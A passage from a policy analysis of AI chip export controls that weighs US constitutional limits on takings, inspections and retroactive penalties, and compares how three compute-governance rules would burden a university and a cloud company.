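The rule also limited where approved cloud companies could put their chips. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), US and some allied firms with a universal authorisation had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. A firm with 100,000 H100s, 40,000 of them outside those countries, could comply by moving 15,000 or by adding 60,000 inside them. A percentage limit on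 installed chips therefore encourages a growing firm to buy more, while a firm that can't expand has to move old hardware.

Nobody knows how well any of this would have worked. According to the November 2026 rule, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, its predecessor "has never been enforced". ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* attributes the withdrawal to complaints from technology companies and middle-group countries, which argued that the limits might push buyers towards China. The European Commission also objected to the second-tier status of some EU members. BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* confirms that the earlier rule was not formally rescinded until 19 November 2026.

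The January 2026 licensing policy for China (Federal Register, 2026) instead caps shipments of each product based on its US sales. An exporter can check its compliance from its own records, without knowing what any country already owns. But because the cap does not account for hardware already in China, it gives little indication of how much computing power China will end up with.

### What can a government demand of lawful owners?

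The US Constitution would probably allow most of these designs, though confiscation without payment would be legally risky. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that this requirement covers movable goods as well as land. Officials who seized lawfully owned H100s for public use would therefore normally have to pay for them.

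A rule that reduces a chip's value but leaves it with its owner is harder to challenge than one that takes the chip away. Courts usually apply the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), which weighs the owner's loss, the expectations behind the investment and the character of the government's action. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling artefacts made with eagle feathers, including ones made before the law, partly because owners could still keep and display them. A US company that can run its A100s but can't sell them abroad has lost less than those owners did. An owner who bought after October 2022 would also struggle to argue that export limits were unexpected.

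A government that wanted monitoring devices in data centres would be legally safer requiring owners to buy them than attaching its own. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the US Supreme Court ruled that a law forcing landlords to accept a cable company's equipment on their buildings was a taking, however small the equipment. The opinion suggested that the answer might differ if the landlord owned the equipment.

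Inspections are easier to defend. *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) treated a right of entry for union organisers as a taking, but the Court distinguished this from safety inspections and from access that an owner grants in return for a permit. The Fourth Amendment still limits searches, and under *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) a business must usually have a chance to contest a demand for its records before it is penalised for refusing.

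The law on mandatory firmware is less settled. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) cites the FBI's 2016 attempt to make Apple help it get into a suspected terrorist's iPhone. The bureau found another way in before a court decided whether it could force the company to help. The paper recommends that on-chip checks collect only what the rule needs, such as whether a training run has passed a threshold, and not the training data.

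The weakest point of a ban on possession may be its statutory authority, as it was for the US ban on bump stocks, devices that make a rifle fire faster. In 2018 the government gave owners 90 days to destroy or surrender them, without compensation. A federal appeals court rejected a claim for payment in 2021, but the Supreme Court struck down the ban in 2024 because the statute behind it didn't cover bump stocks. Statutory authority could matter just as much for chips, since the law firm WilmerHale and others doubt that Congress gave the Bureau of Industry and Security power over rented computing.

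Due process, the Constitution's guarantee of fair legal procedure, is a stronger argument against punishing past conduct. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside penalties on broadcasters who had no fair notice of the standard they broke. *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988) held that agencies need express authority from Congress to make retroactive rules. National Law Review calls BIS's new reading of its 2023 rule retroactive. BIS can reply that it is only explaining the existing rule, but a company fined for a contract signed in 2024 would have a good argument. Its argument would be much weaker against a rule that applied only to future use of the same chips.

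Legal challenges may also be hard to bring. Huizenga's text adopts a section of export law that exempts most decisions from the usual court review of agency action, although constitutional claims can probably still proceed. Foreign companies with no substantial US connection generally can't use the US Constitution to protect property abroad. The Malaysian operator would have to seek relief from its own government, or perhaps under an investment treaty.

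### A university and a cloud company

Suppose a university owns 500 A100s and a cloud company in the same country owns 20,000 H100s, all lawfully bought. The country then adopts one of three rules. The first exempts existing chips for four years and then bans them. The second requires timed location checks, or a yearly audit for chips that can't do them. The third requires a permit for any training run above 10²⁵ operations.

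| | University: 500 A100s | Cloud company: 20,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power in H100-equivalents | 158 | 20,000 |
| Cost of replacement chips after four years | About $0.8 million | About $97 million |
| Yearly location check | Inspector counts 63 servers | Software, with perhaps 20 false alarms a month |
| Time to reach 10²⁵ operations at 40 per cent of peak | Five years | 15 days |

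The end date would burden both owners by less than their full replacement bills, because they would buy new chips eventually. On the earlier figures, the university's A100s would cost more to run than new chips by the fourth year. If it replaced a fifth of them each year, it would have only 100 left to remove. The cloud company would have to replace its H100s less than a year early, at an extra cost of about $4 million. With a two-year deadline, the extra cost would be about $38 million.

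The location check costs the university more per chip. An audit costing $20,000 (an invented figure) would come to $40 for each A100, while the landmark servers described earlier would cost $2.50 to $12.50 for each H100. A regulator could spare the university the audit by accepting a signed statement. Huizenga's text allows this for organisations that the secretary considers reliable, and a public university with an inventory might well qualify.

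The permit rule would affect the university only if it pooled its chips with others. The cloud company would have to watch its customers closely, because a customer that rented half the fleet for a month could pass the threshold. If the government is mainly worried about large training runs, it should choose the permit rule and focus its inspections on the cloud company's records. If it is more worried about smuggling, the university needs attention too, because its 63 servers would fit in one lorry.
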